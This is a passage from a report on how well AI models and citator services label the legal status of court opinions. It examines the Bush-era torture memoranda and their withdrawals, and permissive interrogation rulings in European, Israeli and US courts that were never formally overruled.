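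Zhang and colleagues gave models the whole opinion. For each of their 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, the model received the full text of the later decision, with a median length of 17,607 words. It then had to do three tasks:

- name the case or cases that the decision overruled;
- say whether the decision overruled a particular earlier case, with "true", "false" or "unknown" as the possible answers (the right answer was always "true");
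- say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible, so that the right answer was always "false".

The table shows the accuracy of the two best models. The last three rows break down the first task by the date of the overruling decision.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the overruled case | 71.2% | 73.3% |
| Confirming the overruling | 75.4% | 42.4% |
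| Rejecting the reversed claim | 100% | 100% |
| Naming, decisions of 1810–1881 | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Naming, decisions of 1882–1953 | 53.8% | 72.3% |
| Naming, decisions of 1954–2025 | 82.5% | 74.7% |

The other three models did much worse on the first two tasks. Some wrong answers on the first task were incomplete, naming only one of two cases that the opinion had overruled. In others, the model named a case that the opinion merely cited or didn't mention at all. One model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case.

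GPT-5's accuracy drops sharply on older decisions, while Gemini's drops only slightly. The oldest group contains just 17 pairs, so its percentages are rough, but GPT-5 was also much weaker on the 65 pairs in the middle group. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic terminology and different citation conventions. The decline would affect a corpus of historical case law more than one of recent government memoranda.

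Gemini scored 42.4% on the second task mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Of its other 105 answers, 100 were right. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times and wrongly denied 55 overrulings. Gemini's behaviour is arguably better for labelling, because a document marked "unknown" can go to a human reader, while nothing distinguishes a false "still good law" from a correct label. A serious gap in the task is that the right answer was always "true", so the results can't show how often a model would report an overruling that never happened.

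Gao's test for the Free Law Project included 100 cases that the later court had not overruled for every 15 that it had. It could therefore measure both recall, the share of real overrulings that a model finds, and precision, the share of reported overrulings that are real. No model led on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90% and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 80%, and Mistral Large was the only one with precision above 80%.

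### Results from 2026

Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tests. The results published in 2026 cover a wider range of treatments, but some are for older systems. Demir and Canbaz found the full text of the later opinion for 239 of the case relationships Hellyer studied, then asked four models from 2025 to classify the treatment. They scored the answers once with 16 detailed labels and once with five broad ones: invalidated, criticized or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, and neutral.

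Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed ones, with 67.7%. But most of the sample consists of distinguished cases, so a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65% on the broad labels.

The results for individual labels are more useful. Gemini found 70% of the invalidated cases, and 84% of the cases it labelled invalidated were correct. It found only 55% of the criticized or questioned cases. GPT-5-mini identified two of the six relationships labelled "overruled". It did better when a court reported that another court had overruled a case, identifying 13 of 18, perhaps because courts say this more plainly.

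One error involved *Kail v. Heckler*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision. A later court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail* too broadly, and the model treated this as narrowing *Kail* itself. LawNext's *Free Legal Research Site Descrybe.ai Launches a Paid Suite* (2025) describes a similar mistake by a commercial AI citator, which put a caution flag on a Massachusetts decision that a later court had cited with approval. The reviewer thought the position of the citation might have confused a human editor too.

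GPT-5-mini was wrong on about a third of the relationships, as Shepard's and KeyCite were in Hellyer's study, but the models' task was easier. They were given relationships that had already been found, while the citators had to find them among all the opinions courts issue. Demir and Canbaz had also removed the ambiguous relationships. One passage in their paper says the models received only the relevant paragraphs, and another says they received the whole opinion.

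*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also found distinguished and criticized cases especially hard for models to assess. The researchers took paragraphs from legal opinions, replaced a correct citation with a case that the cited authority had distinguished or criticized, and asked models whether the new citation supported the paragraph. The test sets had fewer than 40 examples each, and the researchers call the results exploratory. Filevine says its new citator finds cases that Westlaw and Lexis miss, but its letter gives no error rate.

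The evidence so far suggests that models can detect most explicit overrulings when they are given the right opinion, but are much less reliable on milder treatment. A current model would probably do better, though it is unclear by how much.

### Label errors in a corpus

Even a fairly accurate labeller can produce mostly wrong warnings if few documents deserve one. In a corpus of 100,000 court opinions where 3% are no longer good law, roughly the share in LexisNexis's comparisons, 3,000 opinions are invalid and 97,000 are valid. For simplicity, suppose the model checks one later opinion for each, the one most likely to have affected it.

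If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall in Gao's results was exactly 90% and its F1 score exactly 80%, its precision was 72%. The model would find 13.5 of every 15 overruled cases. At that precision, it would also wrongly report 5.25 of the 100 other cases as overruled, a false alarm rate of 5.25%.

Demir and Canbaz's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash give a second set of rates. The model found 21 of the 30 invalidated cases and wrongly identified about four of the other 209 as invalidated, a false alarm rate of 1.9%. The table applies both sets of rates to the corpus.

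| | Rates from Gao's test | Rates from Demir and Canbaz's test |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid opinions correctly labelled | 2,700 | 2,100 |
| Invalid opinions missed | 300 | 900 |
| Valid opinions labelled invalid | about 5,090 | about 1,860 |
| Share of "invalid" labels that are right | 35% | 53% |
| Opinions with a wrong status | about 5,390 | about 2,760 |

With the first set of rates, about two out of three "invalid" labels are wrong. The labeller gives roughly 5,390 opinions the wrong status, while assuming that every opinion was still good law would give only 3,000 the wrong status. With the second set, the labeller does slightly better than that assumption, but almost half of its "invalid" labels are wrong. Precision falls so far because valid opinions are much more common in the corpus than in either test. Gao called her ratio of 15 to 100 realistic, but LexisNexis's figures suggest about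 three to 97.

A real citator checks every later opinion that cites a case, which makes false alarms more of a problem. If the most severe treatment decides the label, a single false report of an overruling makes a valid opinion's label wrong. Assuming the errors are independent, a valid opinion with 20 citing cases would have about a 66% chance of at least one false report at a false alarm rate of 5.25%, and about a 32% chance at a rate of 1.9%. Simple rules, such as ignoring dissents and any court without the power to overrule the case, could remove many of these errors.

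More citing cases also give editors more chances to notice a real overruling. If they miss a third of the relationships that would reveal it, which is roughly consistent with Hellyer's figures, a case with one such relationship has a 33% chance of keeping a clean record. With three, the chance is under 4%. Famous cases would therefore be more likely than obscure ones to get the right label. This again assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic given how Hellyer saw mistakes spread.

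Both kinds of error could do harm in texts about torture. If a withdrawal is missed, a permissive memorandum still looks like current law. A negative flag wrongly placed on a judgment that enforces the prohibition could make the training data present the prohibition itself as out of date. An overall accuracy figure treats the two errors alike, so a developer would need to count them separately.

False alarms are easier to fix than missed opinions. With the first set of rates, the model marks about 7,800 of the 100,000 opinions as invalid. A team of lawyers could check each of those labels against the later opinion and remove the wrong ones. The 300 missed opinions would stay in the corpus and appear to be good law, because nothing would prompt anyone to check them.

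## The torture memos and the notices that withdrew them

Between 2002 and 2007, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote seven main opinions on what American interrogators could lawfully do to suspected terrorists held abroad. By June 2009 it had withdrawn at least six of them but had published legal reasons for only one withdrawal.

The CIA's interrogation program depended on these opinions. *Declassified Narrative* (Rockefeller, 2009) recounts that the national security adviser approved the agency's first plan in July 2002 on condition that OLC found it lawful. John D. Rockefeller IV, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published the account after the Justice Department and the CIA had worked on the text with his staff. It reports the opinions' conclusions without assessing their merits, so it is more useful for dates and contents than for judging the arguments.

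### The two memoranda of 1 August 2002

Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, issued two memoranda on the same day. The Standards memorandum went to Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and interpreted the federal torture statute in general terms. The Zubaydah opinion, which was secret, went to the CIA and assessed the techniques the agency proposed to use on Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda operative in its custody.

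The statute defines torture as an act specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering, but it doesn't define "severe". In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), Bybee drew on laws about health benefits for a definition. Those laws list severe pain among the symptoms that would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious harm to an organ or bodily function without treatment. Bybee reasoned from them that pain is severe under the torture statute only if it reaches a level like that associated with organ failure or death. This reasoning is weak because the health laws treat severe pain as a warning sign, and a patient can have it without any organ failing. Bybee acknowledged that these laws deal with "a substantially different subject".

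Bybee also set a high bar for mental suffering. It had to result from one of the acts listed in the statute and cause significant harm that lasted, for example, for months or even years. He read the intent requirement narrowly as well. In theory, an interrogator who knew that severe pain would follow but had a different objective had not committed torture, although Bybee expected a jury to infer the intent in such a case.

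The last two parts of the memorandum concern interrogations that might break the law even on this reading. Bybee argued that a prosecution might be unconstitutional because it would interfere with the president's power to conduct the war against al-Qaeda. He added that necessity or self-defence might justify the interrogator's methods. Article 2(2) of the Convention against Torture excludes such justifications.

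In the Zubaydah opinion, OLC applied the statute to a list of techniques, including waterboarding (simulated drowning), and concluded that none of them would violate it, alone or in combination. OLC did not rely on presidential power or consider whether torture could ever be lawful. Much of the analysis relied on information from the CIA, which expected no prolonged mental harm, largely because of the military's experience training its own personnel to withstand interrogation. OLC then reasoned that interrogators who did not expect to cause severe pain or suffering could not have specifically intended to cause it.

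A third document of the same date, a letter from Bybee's deputy John Yoo, dealt with the Convention and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. All three came from the same office, and two came from Bybee. A program that matched withdrawals to documents by date and author could easily label the wrong one. The error would have mattered because the Zubaydah opinion was not withdrawn until almost five years after the Standards memorandum.

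### What replaced the Standards memorandum

OLC withdrew the Standards memorandum in June 2004 and replaced it six months later. It kept the Zubaydah opinion because, according to Rockefeller, it considered that opinion narrower.

The CIA kept interrogating detainees in the meantime. On 22 July 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft confirmed in a letter that the techniques in the Zubaydah opinion, apart from waterboarding, would not violate the Constitution or any statute or treaty. On 6 August, OLC's acting head, Daniel Levin, gave the same advice about waterboarding, subject to the CIA's proposed limits, and said a formal opinion would follow. Neither letter appears in the 2009 withdrawal notices, and a developer who labelled only the seven main opinions would leave both unmarked.

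OLC's opinion of 30 December 2004 supersedes the Standards memorandum "in its entirety", although it rejects only some of the memorandum's arguments. In the definition of severe pain, it rejects the comparison with organ failure and a passage limiting the term to "excruciating and agonizing" pain. It also holds that the statute covers severe physical suffering as distinct from severe physical pain, which Bybee had denied in a footnote.

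OLC took no position on presidential power or the possible defences. It called the earlier discussion of them "unnecessary" and left it out, because considering the limits of any such power would be inconsistent with President George W. Bush's directive that American personnel not engage in torture. A lawyer for a later president who gave no such directive would find that the memorandum had been withdrawn, but that the opinion replacing it did not answer its boldest argument.

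Footnote 8 limits the practical effect of the change. OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees, including the Zubaydah opinion, and did "not believe that any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standards. A member of the public who read the footnote in January 2005 could see that OLC had relaxed its test for severe pain but could not tell which secret conclusions OLC still held.

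The footnote is easier to defend for pain than for suffering. The Zubaydah opinion had found that waterboarding causes no physical pain, and if that were true, a lower threshold for severe pain would make no difference. Suffering became a new issue once OLC treated it as a separate category. The Zubaydah opinion had argued as a fallback that the physical effects did not last long enough to count as suffering, but OLC did not analyze the question under its new standards until May 2005.

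A citator editor would have trouble recording this footnote because it approves a group of earlier opinions without naming any of them. Shepard's might mark that kind of approval with a green diamond.

### The military memorandum of March 2003

On 14 March 2003, Yoo sent William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, a memorandum on the military interrogation of "alien unlawful combatants" held outside the United States. Levin wrote to Haynes about it on 4 February 2005. Both documents appear in the Office of Legal Counsel's *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room*, a web page of records the office has chosen to release.

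The subject line of Levin's letter gives the memorandum's author, title and date but has no verb such as "withdraws" or "supersedes". A program that read only the titles could therefore record that the letter cites the memorandum, but couldn't determine which citator treatment flag to assign.

Footnote 8 made no exception for the 2003 memorandum, so on its own it could suggest that OLC still accepted the memorandum's conclusions. Levin's letter came five weeks after the opinion containing that footnote, and a labeller would need to read the letter before choosing a label.

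### The opinions of 2005 and 2007

Steven Bradbury, Levin's successor in advising the CIA, sent the agency three secret opinions in May 2005. The two dated 10 May applied the standards of the December 2004 opinion, one to the techniques individually and the other to their combined use, and both found no violation of the torture statute. Bradbury was more cautious about waterboarding than Bybee had been. He thought it raised a substantial question under the statute, but concluded that with the CIA's safeguards it would not cause distress intense and lasting enough to be severe physical suffering.

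The opinion of 30 May concerned Article 16 of the Convention, which covers cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment short of torture. The government maintained that Article 16 did not protect detainees held abroad, but had decided to follow its substance as a matter of policy. Because the Senate had tied the article to standards in the US Constitution, OLC asked whether the program would "shock the conscience", a Supreme Court test for government conduct.

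OLC concluded that it would not. It weighed the techniques against the government's interest in preventing attacks and compared them with earlier official practice. It found a strong tradition against coercion in domestic criminal investigations, but also found that the military used stressful techniques to train its own personnel. It concluded from this mixed record that such techniques were not always inconsistent with American practice.

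In December 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which made the standard behind the Article 16 opinion binding for all detainees in US custody. In June 2006 the Supreme Court held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires humane treatment, applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. President Bush had taken the opposite position.

Nobody withdrew the May 2005 opinions at that point. Orpett (2026) recalls in *9/11's Legacy of Torture* that President Bush told the public in 2006 that the Justice Department had reviewed the CIA's methods and found them lawful. Two years later, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence testified that the CIA would need a new legal opinion, based on current law, before it could use waterboarding again. According to Rockefeller, the May 2005 opinions were still OLC precedents at the time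 of that testimony. Shepard's orange Q would roughly fit this situation.

Bradbury's opinion of 20 July 2007 addressed some of the newer law, finding the remaining techniques lawful under Common Article 3, the Detainee Treatment Act and the War Crimes Act. It did not cover waterboarding, which the CIA had removed from its list. Instead of analysing the torture statute again, Bradbury incorporated the May 2005 analysis by reference, so the 2007 opinion depended on the earlier ones.

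### An order covering seven years of advice

Two days after taking office, Barack Obama issued *Executive Order 13491* (2009), which limited interrogators to the techniques in an army manual. Under section 3(c), anyone conducting an interrogation for the US government may not rely on any interpretation of interrogation law that the Justice Department issued between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009. The bar applies unless the attorney general, "with appropriate consultation", provides further guidance.

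Ordinary citator flags do not work this way, because section 3(c) names no individual opinion and identifies no legal error. To apply it, a labeller has to establish three facts about a document:

- the Justice Department issued it;
- its date falls within the period;
- it interprets the law governing interrogation.

The first two are usually in a document's metadata, but the third can be hard to decide. For example, OLC issued an opinion and a letter about conditions of confinement in CIA facilities on 31 August 2006. The letter interprets Common Article 3, which section 3(c) mentions by name, but its subject is detention. Neither of the 2009 withdrawal notices mentions either document.

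A rule based on dates has the advantage of covering documents that nobody thought to list, such as the 2004 letters from Ashcroft and Levin. It also covers Yoo's March 2003 memorandum, whatever effect Levin's letter had on it. But the order does not distinguish a permissive interpretation from the text that corrected it, so it also covers OLC's December 2004 opinion, which had rejected the narrow definition of severe pain.

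Interrogators may not rely on the December 2004 opinion, but neither the order nor the 2009 notices withdrew it. Section 3(c) restricts reliance only "in conducting interrogations", so a prosecutor deciding whether to bring a torture charge could still consult the opinion. Labelling it either "good law" or "withdrawn" would therefore be misleading. An accurate label would have to specify who may not rely on the opinion and in what activity.

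This does not revive the Standards memorandum. OLC had withdrawn it six months before the replacement appeared, and section 3(c) covers it too. A label should record both the June 2004 withdrawal and the supersession, because the withdrawal does not depend on the later opinion's status.

### The notices of April and June 2009

On 15 April 2009, David Barron, then acting head of OLC, withdrew the Zubaydah opinion and the three opinions of May 2005. *Withdrawal of Four Opinions on CIA Interrogations* (Barron, 2009) takes up little more than a page. Most of it quotes section 3(c) and lists the opinions by author, recipient, title and date. It then says that the office had reviewed the opinions in connection with their possible public release and had decided to withdraw them, and that they "no longer represent the views of the Office".

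The notice identifies the four opinions precisely enough for a computer program to match each withdrawal to the right document. It is much less clear about why OLC withdrew them. OLC may have found legal errors, doubted the CIA's facts or wanted to clear away advice that the new president had already set aside. The notice would therefore justify labelling the opinions as withdrawn, but not adding that OLC had found their reasoning mistaken.

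The uncertainty is greatest for the opinions of 10 May 2005, because they applied the standards of the December 2004 opinion, which Barron did not withdraw. He may have accepted those standards and thought Bradbury had misapplied them. But the notice deals only with four opinions then under review for release, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about any other opinion.

*Withdrawal of Opinion on CIA Interrogations* (Barron, 2009) withdrew the July 2007 opinion on 11 June, in almost the same words as the April notice and again without giving legal reasons. For the eight weeks between the notices, the 2007 opinion relied on withdrawn opinions for its reading of the torture statute, but no notice had named it. KeyCite's Overruling Risk icon is meant for cases in this position. The wording of the April notice suggested that its list was incomplete, since it described section 3(c) as covering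 the four opinions "among other things".

The government released the declassified texts of the Zubaydah opinion and the May 2005 opinions on 16 April 2009, the day after Barron withdrew them. Until then the public had seen only a heavily redacted version of the Zubaydah opinion, released in July 2008. Anyone assembling a corpus could therefore obtain these four texts only after the opinions had been withdrawn, unlike *Plessy*, which circulated publicly as current authority.

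No court decision provides the missing explanation. *Legal legacy of 9/11 is a lack of accountability for the government* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues that courts have never ruled on the legality of torture and the other abuses that followed the attacks, because they dismissed victims' lawsuits on national security grounds. The piece is advocacy, written by a lawyer for Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA imprisoned in a case of mistaken identity. *Hamdan* did settle which treaty protections applied, but it did not decide whether the CIA's interrogations were lawful. A citator that looked only for court decisions overruling the torture memos would probably find nothing to record.

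### Whether the order and the withdrawals still stand

There appears to be no public report that a later president had revoked Executive Order 13491 by early October 2026, but that does not confirm that the order is still in force. Its status can be checked in the disposition tables of the Office of the Federal Register, whose editors record how executive orders affect one another. The office's *2010 Barack Obama Executive Order Disposition Table*, for example, notes that an order on recruiting students and recent graduates superseded one from 1977. These tables do for executive orders some of what a citator does for cases.

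Even an up-to-date table might not show the status of a particular opinion. Section 3(c) lets the attorney general provide further guidance, which could permit reliance on an old interpretation without changing the order. An editor who tracked only revocations and amendments would not record that guidance.

It is harder to check whether the withdrawals still stand. As of 13 January 2026, OLC's reading room listed no document about interrogation from after 2009, and therefore no reinstatement of any of the seven opinions. But the office treats its records as generally privileged and releases many of them at its own discretion, so it could have reinstated an opinion without telling the public. For the opinions that OLC is known to have withdrawn, the strongest safe label is "withdrawn, with no known reinstatement", along with the date of the last check.

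### How the Justice Department lists the memoranda

All seven opinions appear in the reading room in a long list of titles and dates. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) warns at the top that the views in "some of these records" may not reflect its current views. None of the seven entries shows whether the warning applies to it, so the Standards memorandum is listed in the same way as advice that OLC may still follow.

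Some of the entries do have an asterisk, which refers to a note about files that may not be accessible to people with disabilities. A program collecting the page might mistake it for a withdrawal mark, because the only documents from 2002 to 2007 that have it are the Zubaydah opinion and the three opinions of May 2005, the same four that Barron withdrew in April 2009. But a 1963 memorandum on Puerto Rico also has the asterisk, and the withdrawn opinion of July 2007 does not.

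OLC sometimes adds notes about individual documents, such as a bracketed comment that another version has superseded a memorandum of September 2019. It could add similar comments beside the interrogation opinions in a few words each. The list also includes a memorandum of 15 January 2009 on the "status of certain OLC opinions" issued after the 2001 attacks, but the entry doesn't identify the opinions.

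The memoranda are in OLC's reading room, which is for documents that the office did not select for its formal published opinions. The texts that withdrew them are in the published series, with the 2009 notices in volume 33 and the December 2004 opinion in volume 28. A developer would have to collect both the reading room and the published volumes to get the memoranda together with the 2009 notices.

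Copies on other websites can lack even the general warning. The opening pages of a copy of the Standards memorandum on a Louisiana State University site show the Justice Department's name, the date and Bybee's conclusions, but no notice of the withdrawal.

The table gives the flag that would fit each document, assuming no unpublished act has changed its status. It covers the seven main opinions, plus the December 2004 opinion and the August 2006 documents. "Red" here means OLC has cancelled the document, and "orange" means its status needs a qualification or a further check.

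| Document | Cancelling or limiting act | Reasons given | Flag that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards memorandum, 1 August 2002 | OLC withdrew it in June 2004 and superseded it on 30 December 2004 | Definition of severe pain wrong; discussion of presidential power and defences "unnecessary" | Red: withdrawn and superseded. Note that the replacement did not decide the questions of presidential power and defences |
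| Zubaydah opinion, 1 August 2002 | Barron's notice of 15 April 2009 | No legal reasons | Red: withdrawn without legal reasons |
| Military memorandum, 14 March 2003 | Section 3(c) barred interrogators from relying on it; Levin's letter of 4 February 2005 also concerns it | None in section 3(c); Levin's letter needs checking | Orange: reliance barred in interrogations. Change to red if the letter confirms a withdrawal |
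| Opinion on individual techniques, 10 May 2005 | Barron's notice of 15 April 2009 | No legal reasons | Red: withdrawn without legal reasons |
| Opinion on combined techniques, 10 May 2005 | Barron's notice of 15 April 2009 | No legal reasons | Red: withdrawn without legal reasons |
| Opinion on Article 16, 30 May 2005 | Barron's notice of 15 April 2009 | No legal reasons | Red: withdrawn without legal reasons |
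| Opinion on Common Article 3 and related statutes, 20 July 2007 | Barron's notice of 11 June 2009 | No legal reasons | Red: withdrawn without legal reasons |
| Replacement opinion on the torture statute, 30 December 2004 | Section 3(c); neither 2009 notice names it | No legal reasons | Orange: not withdrawn by either notice, but reliance barred in interrogations |
| Opinion and letter on CIA confinement, 31 August 2006 | Possibly section 3(c); neither 2009 notice names them | No legal reasons | Orange: status unverified |

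## Permissive rulings and writings that were never overruled

OLC withdrew its own memoranda, so an editor can record when each one was withdrawn. There is no such date for the other texts that lawyers have used to defend harsh interrogation, because they are either judgments that were never overruled or books and articles, which courts cannot overrule.

### The five techniques

In August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began to intern terrorism suspects without trial. The police picked out fourteen men that year for special interrogation. They hooded the men, made them stand for hours in a stress position against a wall, played continuous loud noise, and kept them short of sleep, food and drink. An official inquiry found that one man spent 29 hours in total at the wall. The police had learned these "five techniques" in April, at a seminar run by the English Intelligence Centre.

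Ireland brought a case against the United Kingdom under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined complaints before they reached the European Court of Human Rights, called the techniques a modern system of torture. The British government did not contest that opinion, but the court rejected it in *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978). The judges held that the techniques were inhuman and degrading, and so breached Article 3, but lacked the "particular intensity and cruelty" that the word torture implies. They reasoned that the Convention reserved a "special stigma" for torture, which differed from inhuman or degrading treatment mainly in how intensely the victim suffered.

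*Separate Opinion of Judge Evrigenis* (1978) explains why he could not accept the court majority's view on torture. The research site Lexploria lists the opinion as a separate document, with no citations to or from it, so a corpus built from such records could include the majority's classification without the dissent.

The judgment is permissive only in how it classified the techniques. The judges described the ban in Article 3 as absolute, even in a public emergency, and the British government had already promised in February 1977 not to use the techniques again. Article 3 forbids both torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, so the classification gave the United Kingdom only a milder word for what it had done. It matters more under the US torture statute, which covers only torture, because it can determine whether an interrogator has committed the crime.

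Ireland later told the court that Israel in 1999 and the United States in 2002 had relied on the 1978 judgment to argue that their own conduct was not torture. Bybee's Standards memorandum discussed the judgment at length. The Justice Department opinion that replaced the memorandum still cited it in a footnote, by way of a handbook on the Convention against Torture, to support the distinction between torture and lesser ill-treatment. The footnote added, accurately, that the court's later judgments had kept the distinction, but the three it listed did not include the one in which the court had changed where it drew that distinction.

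### A higher standard without an overruling

French police arrested Ahmed Selmouni in November 1991 on suspicion of drug trafficking. Over several days of questioning, they beat him repeatedly, dragged him by the hair, and threatened him with a blowlamp and then a syringe. France relied partly on the 1978 judgment to argue that this was not torture. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Case of Selmouni v. France* (1999). It called the Convention a "living instrument" and wrote that acts it had once classified as inhuman and degrading treatment "could be classified differently in future", because protecting human rights required an increasingly high standard.

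They also used a newer definition. In 1978 the court had drawn on a 1975 UN declaration, which described torture as an "aggravated and deliberate form" of ill-treatment. By 1999 the Convention against Torture was in force, and the judges found that Selmouni's pain and suffering had been "severe" within the meaning of its first article.

The judges did not overrule the 1978 judgment in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*. They cited it with approval several times, for the absolute ban, the special stigma of torture and the meaning of inhuman and degrading treatment. Their statement about reclassification mentions only "certain acts" and does not name the case. An editor who classified each reference to the case would probably record approval.

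To catch the change, the editor would have to notice a passage that does not cite the 1978 judgment and work out which part of that judgment the passage weakens. Even then, the editor could not be sure that hooding, noise and wall-standing would now count as torture, because Selmouni's case was about beatings and threats.

In 2014, after the broadcaster RTÉ drew attention to documents in the British archives, the Irish government asked the European Court of Human Rights to revise the finding in its 1978 judgment. Ireland argued that a psychiatrist called by the British government had misled the Commission about the techniques' long-term effects, and that the British government had withheld information. The court dismissed the request by six votes to one in *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (2018). The judges doubted that the documents proved the psychiatrist had misled the Commission,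 and they held that the court had already known in 1978 how little the British government was cooperating.

The 2018 judges also reasoned that, whatever the documents showed, better evidence about long-term effects might not have changed the 1978 ruling, because the 1978 judges had not mentioned those effects when they explained why the techniques fell short of torture. The 2018 judges acknowledged *Selmouni* but held that they had to apply the law as it stood in 1978, since a party cannot use revision to obtain "a review in the light of the Court's subsequent case-law". In September 2018 a panel of five judges refused to refer the case to the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, according to the legal blog obiterj (2018).

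A citator would list the refusal in the judgment's direct history, where readers could easily mistake it for confirmation. Amnesty International (2018) warned against that reading on the day of the decision, pointing out that the court had not ruled on whether the five techniques are torture "as it is legally defined today".

The UK Supreme Court came closer to addressing that question three years later. Francis McGuigan, one of the fourteen men, and the daughter of Séan McKenna, another of them, had challenged a police decision not to investigate who had authorized the techniques. RTÉ (2021) opens its report by saying that the court had recognized that the men were tortured, and quotes the judges as finding it likely that the treatment "would be characterised today, applying the standards of 2021, as torture". But UK Human Rights Blog's *One date to rule them all* (2022) quotes another passage,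 in which the judges called the standards of 2021 "strictly irrelevant" to the legal test before them, because the Strasbourg court had held in 1978 that the treatment was not torture.

The old finding still had practical effects. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Margaret McQuillan for Judicial Review* (2021), the judges decided that the Convention did not oblige the police to investigate, partly because the new documents added little to what people knew in 1978. They cited the 2018 refusal in support. They quashed the police decision on a different ground, that it relied on a seriously flawed report.

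*Ireland v. the United Kingdom* is both a final decision between two states and a precedent about the meaning of torture. The decision still stands, and British judges relied on it in 2021, but it is at best an unsafe guide to what counts as torture now. A developer who labelled it only "good law" would mislead a model about its value as a precedent, and labelling it only "outdated" would wrongly suggest that the decision no longer stands.

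### Israel's necessity defence

A few weeks after *Selmouni*, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on similar methods. The General Security Service, Israel's domestic intelligence agency, had used physical pressure on Palestinian suspects for years. In 1987, a commission of inquiry led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, had approved a "moderate" degree of such pressure. The commission relied on the criminal-law defence of necessity, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm.

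Nine judges decided *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* on 6 September 1999. The agency's interrogators had violently shaken suspects, made them crouch on the tips of their toes, and tied them in a painful position on a low, tilted chair with a sack over the head and loud music playing. Aharon Barak, the court's president, wrote that the agency could not use these methods because it had no more power than ordinary police investigators and no law authorized them. He did not decide whether the methods were torture.

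Barak also rejected necessity as a source of authority for the agency. The defence concerns a person reacting to an unforeseen emergency, so an agency cannot turn it into standing instructions. An individual interrogator facing prosecution could still raise it. Barak added that the attorney general could set guidelines on when not to prosecute interrogators who claimed necessity, and he left parliament to decide whether to grant the agency wider powers, within constitutional limits.

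The ruling therefore forbids the methods but keeps an excuse for some of the people who use them. Either part can be quoted without the other. Bybee's Standards memorandum treated the ruling, like the 1978 judgment, as an example of a court that had considered harsh methods without calling them torture.

Two later judgments broadened the necessity excuse. In *Abu Ghosh v. Attorney General* (2017), a man whom the agency had interrogated ten years earlier asked the Supreme Court to order a criminal investigation. The judges accepted that interrogators had used "special" methods on him but held that he had not shown torture, and they left the attorney general's decision not to prosecute in place. They also found no fault in internal guidelines under which interrogators consult senior officials before using such methods. This is difficult to reconcile with Barak's view of necessity as an improvised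 response, because an interrogator who asks permission first is following a procedure.

In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the judges again refused to order an investigation. They read the necessity defence's immediacy requirement as applying to the need to act, not to the moment when the harm would occur. An interrogator can therefore claim necessity over a hidden store of weapons that nobody is about to use, even though the usual justification for the defence is a ticking bomb.

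In both cases the judges presented themselves as applying the 1999 ruling. A citator would probably show it as followed, which would accurately reflect their approval but would not show that the exception had grown considerably since 1999. Panels of three judges would also be unlikely to announce that they were overruling a panel of nine. The Committee Against Torture has urged Israel to make the defence unavailable for torture, but an editor who tracked only judgments would not record its recommendations.

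### The Miami kidnapping

In a case about a confession, a US federal appeals court came close to approving violence to save a life. Jean Leon and an accomplice kidnapped Louis Gachelin, a Miami taxi driver, and demanded a ransom from his family. Leon met Gachelin's brother to collect $4,000 and drew a gun on him. Police officers who had come with the brother arrested Leon and asked where Gachelin was. When Leon refused to answer, they twisted his arm behind his back and choked him until he told them. They then rescued Gachelin.

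At the police station, detectives who had neither used nor witnessed the force explained Leon's rights to him, and he confessed in full. They had his confession both orally and in writing about five hours after the arrest. A jury convicted him of kidnapping and a firearms offence. Prosecutors never tried to use what he had said in the parking lot, so the Eleventh Circuit in *Leon v. Wainwright* (1984) only had to decide whether the violence made the second confession involuntary as well.

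The judges held that the first officers' use of force did not make Leon's second statement involuntary, because there had been a sufficient "break in the stream of events" between the two statements. They cited the new setting, the new officers, the careful explanation of Leon's rights and the need to save the driver's life. The last reason explains why the first officers used force but not, on its face, why Leon later spoke freely.

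The Florida court that heard the case earlier had supplied the missing step in *Leon v. State* (1982). It reasoned that Leon must have known the officers attacked him only to find the driver, so he had no reason to expect more violence once he had told them where the driver was. The court called this "the perhaps unique case" in which making the first statement helped to remove the effect of the coercion behind it. It also called the force "understandably motivated" by the need to find the victim.

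The federal judges went further, describing the officers as "acting in a reasonable manner" to protect someone from injury or death, though they wrote in the same paragraph that they did not "sanction the use of force and coercion by police officers". The officers were neither on trial nor being sued in this case, so the court did not need to decide whether they had behaved reasonably. The remark is therefore dictum, which does not bind later courts, but a writer looking for judicial support for emergency torture could still quote it.

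A legal database lists *Parker v. Turpin* and *People v. Douglas* among the later cases that cite the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Leon*. Both courts cited *Leon* on when a second confession is voluntary, not on whether the officers acted reasonably. The database shows no overruling. Editors writing headnotes for the opinion would probably focus on confessions and might not write one for the remark about the officers.

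The remark might also never receive a red flag, however many judges disagree with it. Only the full Eleventh Circuit or the US Supreme Court could overrule the decision. But a later court that thought the police had acted unlawfully would not need to overrule *Leon*, because the remark is dictum. The court could decline to follow it without mentioning the case at all.

### Scholars who defend torture, and their critics

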